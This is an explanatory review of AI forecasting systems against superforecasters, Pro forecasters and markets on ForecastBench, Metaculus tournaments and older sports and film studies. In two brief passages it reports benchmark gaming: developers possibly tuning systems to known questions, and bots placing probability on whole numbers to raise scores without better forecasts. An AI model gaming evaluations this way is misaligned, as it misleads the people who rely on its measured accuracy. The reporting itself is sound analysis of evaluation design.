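The two columns are not directly comparable, because a larger share of people in the survey had a child, which makes a high F1 easier to reach. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both of the best models on the same people from the survey, the register model still had the larger squared error. Its accuracy barely improved beyond about 100,000 training cases, so a shortage of training cases was not the main problem. Two newer methods, a version of life2vec and a fine-tuned language model, both scored 0.57 on the register data, slightly below an established method that combines many decision trees.

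People's stated intentions, which are themselves forecasts, made the biggest difference. A formula that used only people's answers about whether and when they expected to have a child outperformed 62 per cent of the models that competed on the survey data. When the researchers removed those answers from two of the strongest models, performance dropped substantially. The missing-data objection is therefore partly right, at least for births, because asking people about their plans improved predictions more than adding millions of records did.

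To estimate how accurate predictions could become with better data, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which only age, having a partner and intentions determined people's plans. How quickly a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy ended in a birth and whether contraception failed were left to chance. A model given all three facts about everyone still made errors, and its F1 is the ceiling in the table. The range for that ceiling depends mainly on whether contraceptive failure accounts for 1 per cent or 17 per cent of births. Xu and colleagues review more general ways to estimate such limits, but few life outcomes have a random component that biologists have measured so well.

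The true ceiling is probably lower than the simulation's estimate, because simulated couples never separate or change their minds, and everyone who wants a child starts trying immediately. It could also be higher, because medical tests might predict some of what the simulation treats as chance. To reach the estimated ceiling, the best survey model would need to raise its recall from 66 per cent to between 83 and 99 per cent without losing precision. Over all the rounds of the survey contest, recall among the leading high-precision models rose by 8 percentage points.

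## AI and superforecasters on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is an ongoing test in which people and AI systems give probabilities for events in fields such as politics, economics, war and sport. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes the scores on a leaderboard. In July 2024, superforecasters were clearly more accurate than any AI system. By July 2026, the institute thought that several systems had probably caught up. But the human scores still date from July 2024, the only time the superforecasters have taken part. The institute announced a new round with them for autumn 2026, and no results had appeared by early December.

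### Why the questions have no answers yet

A language model learns from text written before a certain date, its *training cutoff*. A 2026 model asked whether a nuclear weapon was detonated in 2023 can answer from memory instead of forecasting. In a *backtest*, researchers ask a model about past events and try to avoid this problem by choosing events from after its cutoff.

Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) explain in *ForecastBench* why this can fail. The stated cutoff may be wrong, because later stages of training can add newer facts. Every new model has a later cutoff, so a fixed set of questions soon becomes useless. Developers who can see the answers may also tune a system to do well on those particular questions, which is hard for outsiders to detect.

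Web search can also leak answers. A backtest has to hide every page published after the forecast date, but search engines sometimes misdate pages. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes a system that scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). According to the review, some of the articles the system retrieved plausibly gave away answers. The system also scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, before its forecasts were adjusted by Platt scaling, which pushes probabilities towards or away from 50 per cent to fit how often events happen. The crowd's forecasts did not get the same correction. Danny Halawi, one of the ForecastBench researchers, found informally that the result did not hold on other questions. Even without these problems, 177 questions are far too few to establish a lead of 0.0018.

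ForecastBench avoids leakage by asking only about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so neither the training data nor the web can contain the answers. AI teams receive the questions 24 hours before their forecasts are due. Questions lose this protection once their outcomes are known. The same review reports that another system scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on two ForecastBench rounds, but this was also a backtest because those rounds had already resolved.

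With live questions, researchers have to wait for the outcomes, and they can't repeat a test under the same conditions because the web has changed in the meantime. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) proposes a backtest, currently of 287 questions, that researchers can regenerate for later dates so that the questions fall after each new model's training cutoff. Live questions are still the safer evidence for a claim that AI has matched the best human forecasters.

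### The questions and the human panel

ForecastBench now releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half are *market questions* from the forecasting sites Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One such question asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are *dataset questions*, which a program writes by filling in templates from data series. One of these asked whether the Philippines would have more riots over a 30-day period than its recent average. For each dataset question, forecasters give probabilities for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

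The prompt for a market question can include the site's own forecast from the day the institute drew up the questions, ten days before forecasts are due. This forecast is called the *market price*, although nobody trades on Metaculus and its figure is a combination of users' forecasts.

For the human comparison, Karger and colleagues picked 200 questions from the July 2024 round. They recruited 500 members of the public, who each spent an hour on 20 questions, and 39 superforecasters, who had nine days. Each superforecaster first answered 20 questions alone. From about halfway through, they could see one another's forecasts, discuss them and answer more questions. On average, eight superforecasters answered each question, and the median of their answers became the group's forecast.

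The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The overall score is the average of the other two.

| July 2024 questions | Dataset | Market | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

The superforecasters' lead over the model was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Both answered the same questions, so neither benefited from an easier set. The model did worse than the public on market questions, even though its prompt included the market price.

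### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Newer models have never answered the superforecasters' questions, so ForecastBench adjusts every score for difficulty. For market questions, the adjustment subtracts the error of the market price on the day forecasts were due:

adjusted score = (forecast − outcome)² − (market price − outcome)²

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.8, the market's probability is 0.7, and the event happens. The forecaster's squared error is 0.04 and the market's is 0.09, so the adjusted score is −0.05. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. The leaderboard then adds back the market's average squared error over all questions, which returns the scores to a familiar scale.

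Many dataset questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from how all the forecasters did on them. It assumes that each score is the sum of the forecaster's general accuracy, the question's difficulty and noise. This lets it compare forecasters who have no questions in common. If A scores 0.04 better than B on one set of questions, and C scores 0.02 better than B on another, the institute estimates that A is 0.02 better than C.

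The inference works only if B's disadvantage is about the same on both sets. If B is unusually weak on the kind of question it shared with A, A will look better than it is. In the comparison with superforecasters, older AI models are B. Each new generation of models makes the chain of comparisons longer and the final comparison less reliable.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that in October 2025 the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25, so the superforecasters' error was 68 per cent lower than that baseline and GPT-4.5's was 60 per cent lower. Several models had also overtaken the general public, whose median forecast fell from second place to 22nd in a year.

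On market questions, however, GPT-4.5 mostly repeated the price in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within about half a percentage point of it. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the model's high market score revealed little about its own ability.

The institute then invited outside teams to enter systems with any tools they liked. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that by January 2026 two of these were tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. One came from xAI, which gave its model Grok 4.20 web search and a programming tool, had it forecast eight times and averaged the answers. The other, from the company Cassi, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts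 from several models and has another model combine them. On market questions, it then compares the result with the price. If the two differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it.

In March the institute began to publish its scores on a new scale, the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Higher is better, and always saying 50 per cent earns 50. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, converted the superforecasters' latest score of 0.086 to 70.6 and the best AI systems' 0.103 to 67.9. (They claimed that the index, like the Brier score, always rewards honest forecasts. After a reader objected, the Forecasting Research Institute conceded that this was wrong, but the mistake doesn't affect the rankings.)

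In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind had likely matched the superforecasters. A straight-line projection had suggested this would happen in November. Cassi's system had also moved ahead of the superforecasters on market questions, the first AI system to do so under its developer's name, though one anonymous entry had also done so. On the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters.

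The institute tested whether each system's overall score differed from the superforecasters' by more than chance would explain. For Cassi, the one-sided p-value was 0.41. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41 per cent of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries and 0.14 for DeepMind's. All four are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the systems were statistically on par with the superforecasters, but this does not prove that they were equally accurate.

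The institute warned that the human forecasts were two years old, that the statistical link to them was weakening and that the results could change as more questions resolved. It also said that the overlapping margins of error fit parity better than an AI lead. Later summaries have been less cautious. In November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cited ForecastBench and a Metaculus contest as examples of AI forecasters that "equal or beat top human performance".

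### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, businesses and charities, so it would lose business if customers decided that AI was just as good. But most of its objections concern the benchmark's design, and readers can assess those using only the published documents.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the claim of parity, first objects that the human scores are old. AI teams keep improving their systems, while the superforecasters are still judged on their forecasts from July 2024. The age of the scores matters less for deciding whether AI has reached the superforecasters' 2024 level, since that level is fixed and the only problem is whether the difficulty adjustment measures it accurately. It matters more for a customer deciding whether to hire superforecasters or use an AI system now, because today's superforecasters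 can use AI too.

The company also complains that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", although research has found that they do better in teams. The complaint is only partly right, since Karger and colleagues gave them about half of the nine days to see and discuss each other's forecasts. But the panel was small. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, says that even a client's basic order gets at least 16 superforecasters per question, twice the average on ForecastBench. Clients also get updated forecasts as news comes in, whereas ForecastBench scores a single forecast.

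Some readers thought the comparison was unfair to the AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted its October 2025 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter pointed out that the institute was comparing one model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its individual members. This objection applies less to the 2026 systems from Cassi and xAI, which combine several forecasts of their own.

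Good Judgment's third complaint is that many questions reward looking up data. The dataset questions follow known templates, so AI developers can prepare for them in ways the superforecasters could not. Some market questions are similar, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The company says its clients more often ask about new political situations for which there is little data.

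The institute agrees that dataset questions may favour AI, so it gives more weight to Cassi's lead on market questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), the forecaster Robert de Neufville argues that people often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take them too long, whereas an AI system can do the analysis. For a question about Ethiopia, for example, a system from the AI forecasting company Preseen read official election results in Amharic. De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has an interest on the AI side. His argument is plausible, but only for questions on which someone has recorded useful information.

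ForecastBench includes only yes-or-no questions, so it can't establish how well AI would answer the questions Good Judgment's clients ask. Those clients mostly want probabilities for several possible outcomes or for a range of values, and they may also want to know how one event would change the chances of another. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested it in about 2025.

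Good Judgment's last objection is that the leading AI systems may be getting much of their accuracy from market prices, as GPT-4.5 did. It cites a Financial Times test of an AI system on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI did about as well as the market and, according to its written explanations, relied heavily on market-based figures. Good Judgment says its superforecasters beat the market on these decisions. In September 2025, for instance, they put the chance of a rate cut at 100 per cent, while the market-implied chance was in the low 90s.

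This is weak evidence about who forecasts better. The Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test can cover only about 14 decisions. When the cut came, a forecast of 100 per cent had a Brier score of 0, but one of 92 per cent would have scored 0.0064, which is almost as good. The test was also a backtest, though it had controls against leakage. Good Judgment also mentions that Metaculus's Pro forecasters had beaten AI in every quarterly contest, but Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that their lead was no longer statistically significant by summer 2026.

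### Does anyone beat the market price?

The most detailed study of copying on ForecastBench is a pseudonymous forum post, *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). It compared 527 entries with the market price on 423,396 resolved market forecasts. It found that 442 entries did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests.

Dominus's account of how the benchmark works matches the benchmark's own documents on the formula for the Brier Index, the use of the market's error to measure difficulty, and the ten-day-old price in the prompt. The p-values from July also match. The superforecasters' Brier score on market questions is 0.083 in Dominus's post and 0.074 in the original paper. The two need not agree, because Dominus used only the 57 questions that had resolved, while the paper covered 76 and scored those still open against the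 site's current forecast. The count of 442 is less certain, because it rests on Dominus's analysis of the public data files.

The headline also misdescribes the comparison by saying that the entries lost to the price "they were shown". The adjusted scores behind the test use the price from the day forecasts were due, ten days later. That newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 for the older one. Dominus also compares entries with the older price, but more simply and without a significance test. By that measure, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than someone who copied the price from the prompt, and 69 did better. So most entries do lose to the price, but some may have improved on the one they saw.

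Two results came close to beating even the newer price. The table shows how much lower their average errors were on market questions.

| | Difference from the price's Brier score | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 |
| Cassi, May 2026 entry | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 |

Neither range includes zero, so each result would be significant if it were the only test. But some of 527 tests will look significant by luck. Dominus sets aside the 437 entries that were clearly worse than the price before any correction, which leaves 90. Two of those appeared to beat the price, which is about as many as would do so by luck if all 90 were exactly as accurate as the price.

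The post uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5 per cent. It demands stronger evidence from one remarkable result than from many results that point the same way. Cassi's p-value was 0.004, and with 527 tests that would pass only if at least 43 entries had similarly low values. Hardly any did. (In the other direction so many entries had low p-values that the correction slightly raised the count, from 437 to 442.)

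Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be judged without the correction, because the institute and Good Judgment had singled them out weeks earlier. The argument is good for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024. Their p-value of 0.017 suggests they probably did beat the price, though with only 57 questions, it is very uncertain by how much. The argument is weaker for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi's system because it was doing so well on market questions, and many of the same results probably went into Dominus's test. Part of its lead may therefore be luck, as with the winner of any large tournament.

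The failure to beat the price doesn't contradict the institute's claim of parity. The institute compared AI systems with superforecasters, while Dominus compared both with the market. If an AI system and a group of people all copied the market price, their scores would be identical and none would beat the price. Cassi's actual lead over the superforecasters on market questions is 0.0047, much smaller than the margin of error on either score. The data don't show which of the two forecasts better, and they don't firmly establish that either beats the price after accounting for all 527 tests.

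Dominus also found that comparing the published index across dates can be misleading. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August 2026, although their forecasts had not changed. Recent questions had been harder for the market, so the average error that the leaderboard adds back to everyone's score had risen by more than a third. The best AI system's index rose only from 75.8 to 76.6, but this understates its progress, because the index for matching the newer price exactly fell from 76.3 to 72.3 over the same period. The best AI system went from slightly below the price to 4.3 points above it, while the superforecasters' lead over the price shrank from 4.0 points to 3.3. The harder questions lowered everyone's index, but Cassi moved ahead of the superforecasters because it did better against the price.

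### How much the systems rely on the price

ForecastBench runs some of its own models twice on the same questions, with and without the price in the prompt. According to Dominus, their median Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always saying 50 per cent, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models had no search tools, so they had little recent information apart from the price. On average, their adjustments to the price made their forecasts worse.

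It is harder to tell how much the outside systems rely on the market price. In one anonymous entry near the top of the leaderboard, 67 per cent of the forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price, but this doesn't prove that they were copied from it. About half the market questions are priced below 5 per cent or above 95 per cent, and when an event is very unlikely, a forecaster who has never seen the price may also say 1 per cent. The superforecasters had the price too, and some of them used it. One wrote that the market's 36 per cent seemed "about right".

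Subtracting the price's error doesn't reveal who is copying either. *Beyond Brier*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, points out that when everyone answers the same questions, this shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. It also tested a statistic designed to measure what a forecast adds to the price. When the researchers calculated it separately on two random halves of the questions, the rankings had a reliability of only 0.22, compared with 0.87 for ordinary Brier scores.

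The January results offer more direct evidence about Cassi. The company entered its system both with and without the step that compares its forecast with the market price, and the version with that step did better by almost 0.01 on the Brier score. That is more than half of the 0.017 by which it then trailed the superforecasters. The price clearly helped, but a system that only copied it could not have gained the lead over the price that Cassi's newer entry had by August. If that lead lasts as more questions resolve, Cassi must be adding information that the market price lacks.

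## AI and professional forecasters in Metaculus tournaments

In Metaculus tournaments, AI systems and Pro forecasters answer the same questions in the same few days. Comparing them therefore doesn't require the statistical adjustment that ForecastBench needs to compare the AI systems of 2026 with human forecasts from 2024. The AI team was far behind the Pros until mid-2025. In 2026 the results were too close to show which team was better.

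### How the tournaments work

Metaculus calls the series FutureEval and the competing AI systems bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported the results of the spring 2026 round in September, more than four months after it closed. According to Metaculus, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters (Pros) answered a random sample of 99 of these. The sample had 63 yes-or-no questions, 27 that asked for a number and 9 that were multiple choice.

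The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots could not see the Pros' forecasts, so they could not copy them. The bots received each question only for the last hour and a half, which gave them slightly fresher news but much less time.

Metaculus then combined each team's forecasts into one, for example by taking the median probability on yes-or-no questions. It chose the ten bots on the AI team by their scores on questions that the Pros did not get, because choosing them by their scores on the shared questions would have favoured bots that got lucky on those questions.

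The *head-to-head score* compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to whatever actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(AI team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means the teams gave the actual outcome the same probability, and a negative score means the Pros gave it more. If the AI team gives an event a 60 per cent chance, the Pros give it 75 per cent, and it happens, the AI team scores −22. An average of −20 means the AI team typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the Pros, for example 41 per cent instead of 50.

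The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the AI team forecasts 1 per cent, the Pros forecast 10 per cent and the event happens, the AI team scores −230, about ten times the loss in the first example. With Brier scores, this loss would be less than twice the first. A team that forecasts well all season can therefore still lose its lead on one or two questions.

### From a clear gap to parity

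| Tournament | AI team's average score | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.0 |

The first five results come from Metaculus and the last from Wilson, who gives a p-value of 0.935. The margin of error for the last result is calculated from that p-value.

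AI models improved a great deal between mid-2024 and mid-2025, yet the first four scores show no improvement. The margins of error are about 20 points wide, and a true score of −15 in every tournament would fit all four. Metaculus also varied how it chose the AI team. It says it combined nine bots in the first tournament and made a quite different selection in the second. In that second tournament, both the Pros and the best bot were well calibrated, meaning events they called 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time. The Pros were more accurate because they were better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, an ability called resolution in Murphy's decomposition.

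The AI team's score rose by almost 19 points between the April–June 2025 tournament, which had 93 shared questions, and spring 2026. That rise is four times the standard error of the difference, which is too large to be explained by chance. The series has no comparison with Pros for autumn 2025, so it can't show whether the improvement was sudden or gradual.

The spring result is stronger evidence of parity than a test with wide margins of error can provide. The score typically varied by about 18 points from question to question, down from about 42, because the teams' forecasts had become more alike. As a result, 99 questions were enough to rule out a gap anywhere near as large as the one in 2025, but far too few to show who was ahead. By the sample-size formula used earlier, confirming a true lead of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions, or more than five years of tournaments at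 three a year.

The Pros did better than the AI team on 64 per cent of the spring questions, but many of the AI team's wins were larger. Slight overconfidence among the Pros could explain this. Suppose an event has a 90 per cent chance of happening, and the AI team forecasts 90 per cent while the Pros forecast 95. The Pros score 5 points more than the AI team if the event happens and 69 points less if it does not. On such questions they win nine times out of ten but score about 2 points less on average. Another possible explanation is luck on a few questions.

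The Pros may have used AI, as many top forecasters now do. If so, the scores understate how far AI has progressed relative to people working without it.

### Individual forecasters and types of question

Metaculus also ranked individual people and bots together by *peer score*, which measures how much better a forecaster's logarithmic score is than the average entrant's on the same question. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot.

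That ranking adds up points, so it penalises bots for missing questions. GreeneiBot2, the best bot, averaged 20.49 points on 94 questions, almost the same as the ninth-placed Pro's 20.57 on 98. Preseen-Chestnut, a bot from the forecasting company Preseen, averaged 23.16, higher than six of the Pros, but it answered only 71 questions and its margin of error is about 12 points either way. Cassi's system, which had moved ahead of the superforecasters on ForecastBench's market questions, averaged 17.43, below all ten Pros. Its margin of error also overlaps with theirs.

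The Pros' advantage was clearer between individuals than between teams because combining bots improved their scores. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. By summer, the gap between individuals had also narrowed. Wilson reports that only four of the ten Pros beat every bot.

In spring the AI team trailed by 2.51 points on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 on multiple-choice questions, and led by 3.47 on numeric questions. In April–June 2025 it had trailed on all three types, by 14.8, 32.9 and 23.2 points in the same order. The samples are small, especially for multiple choice, so the order of the three types may change.

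Part of the lead on numeric questions may come from how forecasters enter their answers. People shape a probability curve by clicking on a screen, while a bot can submit an exact curve as data. Some developers exploited this on questions with whole-number answers by having their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without improving the forecasts. Metaculus converts such questions to a different format when it notices the problem.

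### The Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to anyone. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Cup that ended on 5 September 2026, which was the first Cup an AI had won. Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang of Texas, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. In the previous Cup, people took first and second place and Preseen's system took third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

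The Cup is a weaker test of AI against the best human forecasters than the tournaments with Pros. Hundreds of people and bots enter, but the strongest human forecasters may not be among them, and many entrants answer only a few questions. In the spring 2026 Cup, a simple bot that Metaculus ran finished ahead of about 97 per cent of the 1,130 people. But it placed 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

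A Cup has about fifty questions, half as many as the Pros and bots both answer in a tournament. Its scores also cover the whole time a question is open, so entrants do best by getting close to the right answer early and staying there. A bot can check the news every day for four months, whereas a person with a job may forget to update their forecast. Updating diligently is a useful forecasting skill, but the head-to-head score measures a different one, making the best forecast at a given moment.

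A single win shows little in a large contest with few questions. Three of the top five places are better evidence, but how much better depends on how many AI systems were serious contenders. If 10 of 50 equally good entrants were AI systems, at least three of them would reach the top five about 5 per cent of the time. With 20 AI systems, the figure would be about 31 per cent. Bots built on the same language models also tend to make the same mistakes, so they are more likely to finish close together.

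Robert de Neufville, who works with Preseen, wrote in Telling the Future (2026) that Cup results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. But the Cup result is consistent with results from the tournaments against Pros, and Liang's bot was also leading a separate AI-only contest in September. Together, this evidence makes it very likely that the best bots are now close to the best people on questions of this kind.

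The next Cup runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* (2026) announces a year-long contest on about 35 questions, in which AI systems will also be eligible for prizes.

### What the leading systems add to a language model

Metaculus runs its own simple bots to see what language models can do with little help. Each bot searches for news about a question and gives the results to a model with about 30 lines of instructions. Metaculus tells the model to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and what could lead to a yes or a no. It also reminds the model that the world usually changes slowly. The model forecasts five times, and the bot combines the forecasts.

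The leading systems do more research. GreeneiBot2's developer says it runs several news and web searches in parallel, takes screenshots of the pages that will settle the question, and has models read them. It then produces several forecasts and combines them. Preseen's system monitored Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travels. Mantic, a British company, gives its system specialised, paywalled datasets. Some developers also have models from different companies investigate parts of a question and debate the answer.

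These additions used to make little difference. In April–June 2025, a simple bot using OpenAI's o3 came second out of 96. The best simple bot came 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. That decline somewhat overstates the value of the additions, because Metaculus did not update its simple bots during the spring season. The best one used GPT-5.1, while most of the leading developers who described their systems had moved to GPT-5.4.

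A comparison from autumn 2025 avoids this problem. The five best bots with extra steps beat simple bots using the same model by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. Language models had been improving by about 0.9 points a month, so the extra steps were equivalent to around nine months of progress. Astral Codex Ten put the lead of specialised systems over general models at about six months in November 2026. The two estimates use different methods, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the lead is shrinking.

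It is harder to say which additions to a bot help. Metaculus surveyed the developers after the spring tournament and tested whether 33 features of their bots correlated with score. Using GPT-5.4 had the strongest correlation with a high score (0.42), followed by checking similar questions or prediction markets (0.34) and extracting text from web pages (0.33). None of the 33 correlations was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. With only about 40 bots, the survey could easily have missed a useful feature. The correlation with GPT-5.4 may also reflect developer skill, if better developers both choose the newest model and build the rest of their bots more carefully.

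Money and staff don't seem to be decisive. Hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots in spring, and Liang's bot beat systems from four companies that had raised more than $15 million between them.

Combining forecasts helps only if the forecasters are reasonably good. In spring, AI teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, but larger ones did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the best ten. The weaker bots probably shared many errors, such as relying on old news, and combining forecasts can't remove shared errors.

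AI systems also have an advantage in how they can practice. Developers can backtest a system on the same past questions repeatedly, changing its instructions each time, whereas a person who knows the result can't forget it. This resembles practicing in a game simulator, except that developers can replay only events that actually happened.

De Neufville reports that the systems still fail to open some web pages that people can read. They also sometimes rely too heavily on their own reasoning or miss connections that another forecaster would make. Better software should fix the problem with web pages. People also make the other two mistakes, which will probably be harder to eliminate.

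### Long-range, conditional and causal forecasts

Governments and companies often need to look years ahead, and they want to know what would happen if they acted differently. Neither contest tests either kind of prediction well. The spring questions had answers by May 2026, and a Cup lasts four months.

Nobody can yet say how well AI forecasts events five or ten years away, because good AI forecasters haven't existed for that long. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years. The same article cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. So human skill is useful well beyond four months, but the study didn't cover the multi-year periods Riviere meant or test AI.

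*Conditional forecasts* give the probability of one event if another happens, such as a recession if a certain party wins the election. They are slow to test because a question counts only if its condition comes true. If each condition has a one-in-five chance, researchers would need to ask about 3,750 questions to get 750 they can score. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten in November 2026 expected AI systems to improve gradually on their poor results from about 2025, and thought the systems were still behind superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute is working on a new test.

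Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what an action would cause. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The opposition has an 80 per cent chance of winning if the economy is weak and a 40 per cent chance if it is strong. The chance of a recession next year is 70 per cent if the economy is weak and 20 per cent if it is strong, whoever wins. A perfect forecaster would give a 53 per cent chance of recession if the opposition wins and 33 per cent if the government wins. These forecasts make an opposition win look harmful, although the election result has no effect on the economy.

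To find the effect, the forecaster has to compare the two results under the same starting conditions and then average:

effect = average over starting conditions of (chance of recession if the opposition wins − chance if the government wins)

In this example the difference is zero in both a weak and a strong economy, so the effect is zero. A real election would need many more conditions, such as interest rates or a war. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a panel of people but manageable for an AI system. At least one company already tries something like this, according to Astral Codex Ten, but no study has measured how well it works. The method fails if the list leaves out a condition that affects both the election and the economy.

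Researchers can't use history to check a forecast about the effect of an election result, because only one party wins each election. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using Freeciv, a computer game in which players build civilisations over thousands of years. Researchers can save a game, change one decision and replay the game from that point many times to see how the results differ. Forecasting the real world is harder, so AI systems' scores in the game won't match their real-world scores. The researchers hope to learn how much accuracy the systems lose when they move from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones. That loss may be similar in the game and in the real world.

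## Sports, films, start-ups and market prices

A betting market also produces forecasts. If a contract that pays $1 when a team wins sells for 60 cents, the price implies a 60 per cent chance of a win. Traders risk money on these forecasts, but in 2010 researchers at Yahoo found that well-established markets were only slightly more accurate than formulas with two or three terms.

Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, studied more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films. They scored each method by its root-mean-square error:

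RMSE = √(average of (prediction − outcome)²)

Squaring the errors makes large misses count for more, and taking the square root returns the result to the original units. In football, a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 13.3 means that forecasts of the winning margin typically miss by about 13 points. When the forecast is a probability, the RMSE is the square root of the Brier score.

### Simple formulas against markets

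The crudest football forecast gave the home team a 58 per cent chance in every game, because home teams had won 58 per cent of past games. The next formula added the two teams' records over their last 16 games:

home team's chance = 0.58 + (home team's share of wins − visitors' share of wins) ÷ 2

If the home team has won 10 of its last 16 games and the visitors have won 6 of theirs, the forecast is 70.5 per cent. The formula leaves out injuries, tactics and everything else about the game. Goel and colleagues compared it with the Las Vegas betting market. They did the same for baseball, using a home advantage of 54 per cent and records over 162 games.

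Their formula for films used the number of screens on which a film opened and the number of web searches for it in the week before. The market was the Hollywood Stock Exchange, where people trade with play money. Films take in anywhere from hundreds of thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions, so the researchers measured errors in natural logarithms. On that scale, an error of 0.69 means a prediction was off by a factor of about two.

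| RMSE | Football, margin in points | Football, chance of a win | Baseball, chance of a win | Films, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same forecast every time | 14.5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| Simple formula | 13.7 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Market | 13.3 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The market's error was 3 per cent lower than the formula's for football margins and 6 per cent lower for films. In baseball the two errors were equal to two decimal places. The average forecast of football fans in an online contest had an error within 1 per cent of the market's.

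### Three per cent or half as much again

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the paper, thinks the formulas did so well because there is little else to know. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. In sports, he says, knowing about home advantage helps a bit, studying the players closely helps a tiny bit more, and the rest is chance. He therefore expects AI to become at most slightly better than people at forecasting.

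Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies that sport is a poor guide to other events because leagues deliberately keep it unpredictable. They cap salaries and share out new players so that teams stay evenly matched. He also points out that the market's gain was large compared with what the formula had achieved. Knowing the two teams' records cut the error by 0.8 points, from 14.5 to 13.7, and the market cut it by another 0.4. (Alexander calls these percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard.)

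The paper's other figures support him. Goel and colleagues report how well each method separated likely wins from unlikely ones, and squaring their measure gives the resolution term in Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score. This is about 0.029 for the market and 0.020 for the formula, making the market's resolution nearly 50% higher. Both descriptions of the gap are correct, because it is tiny as a share of the total error, which is mostly the uncertainty of evenly matched games, but large as a share of what anyone had managed to predict.

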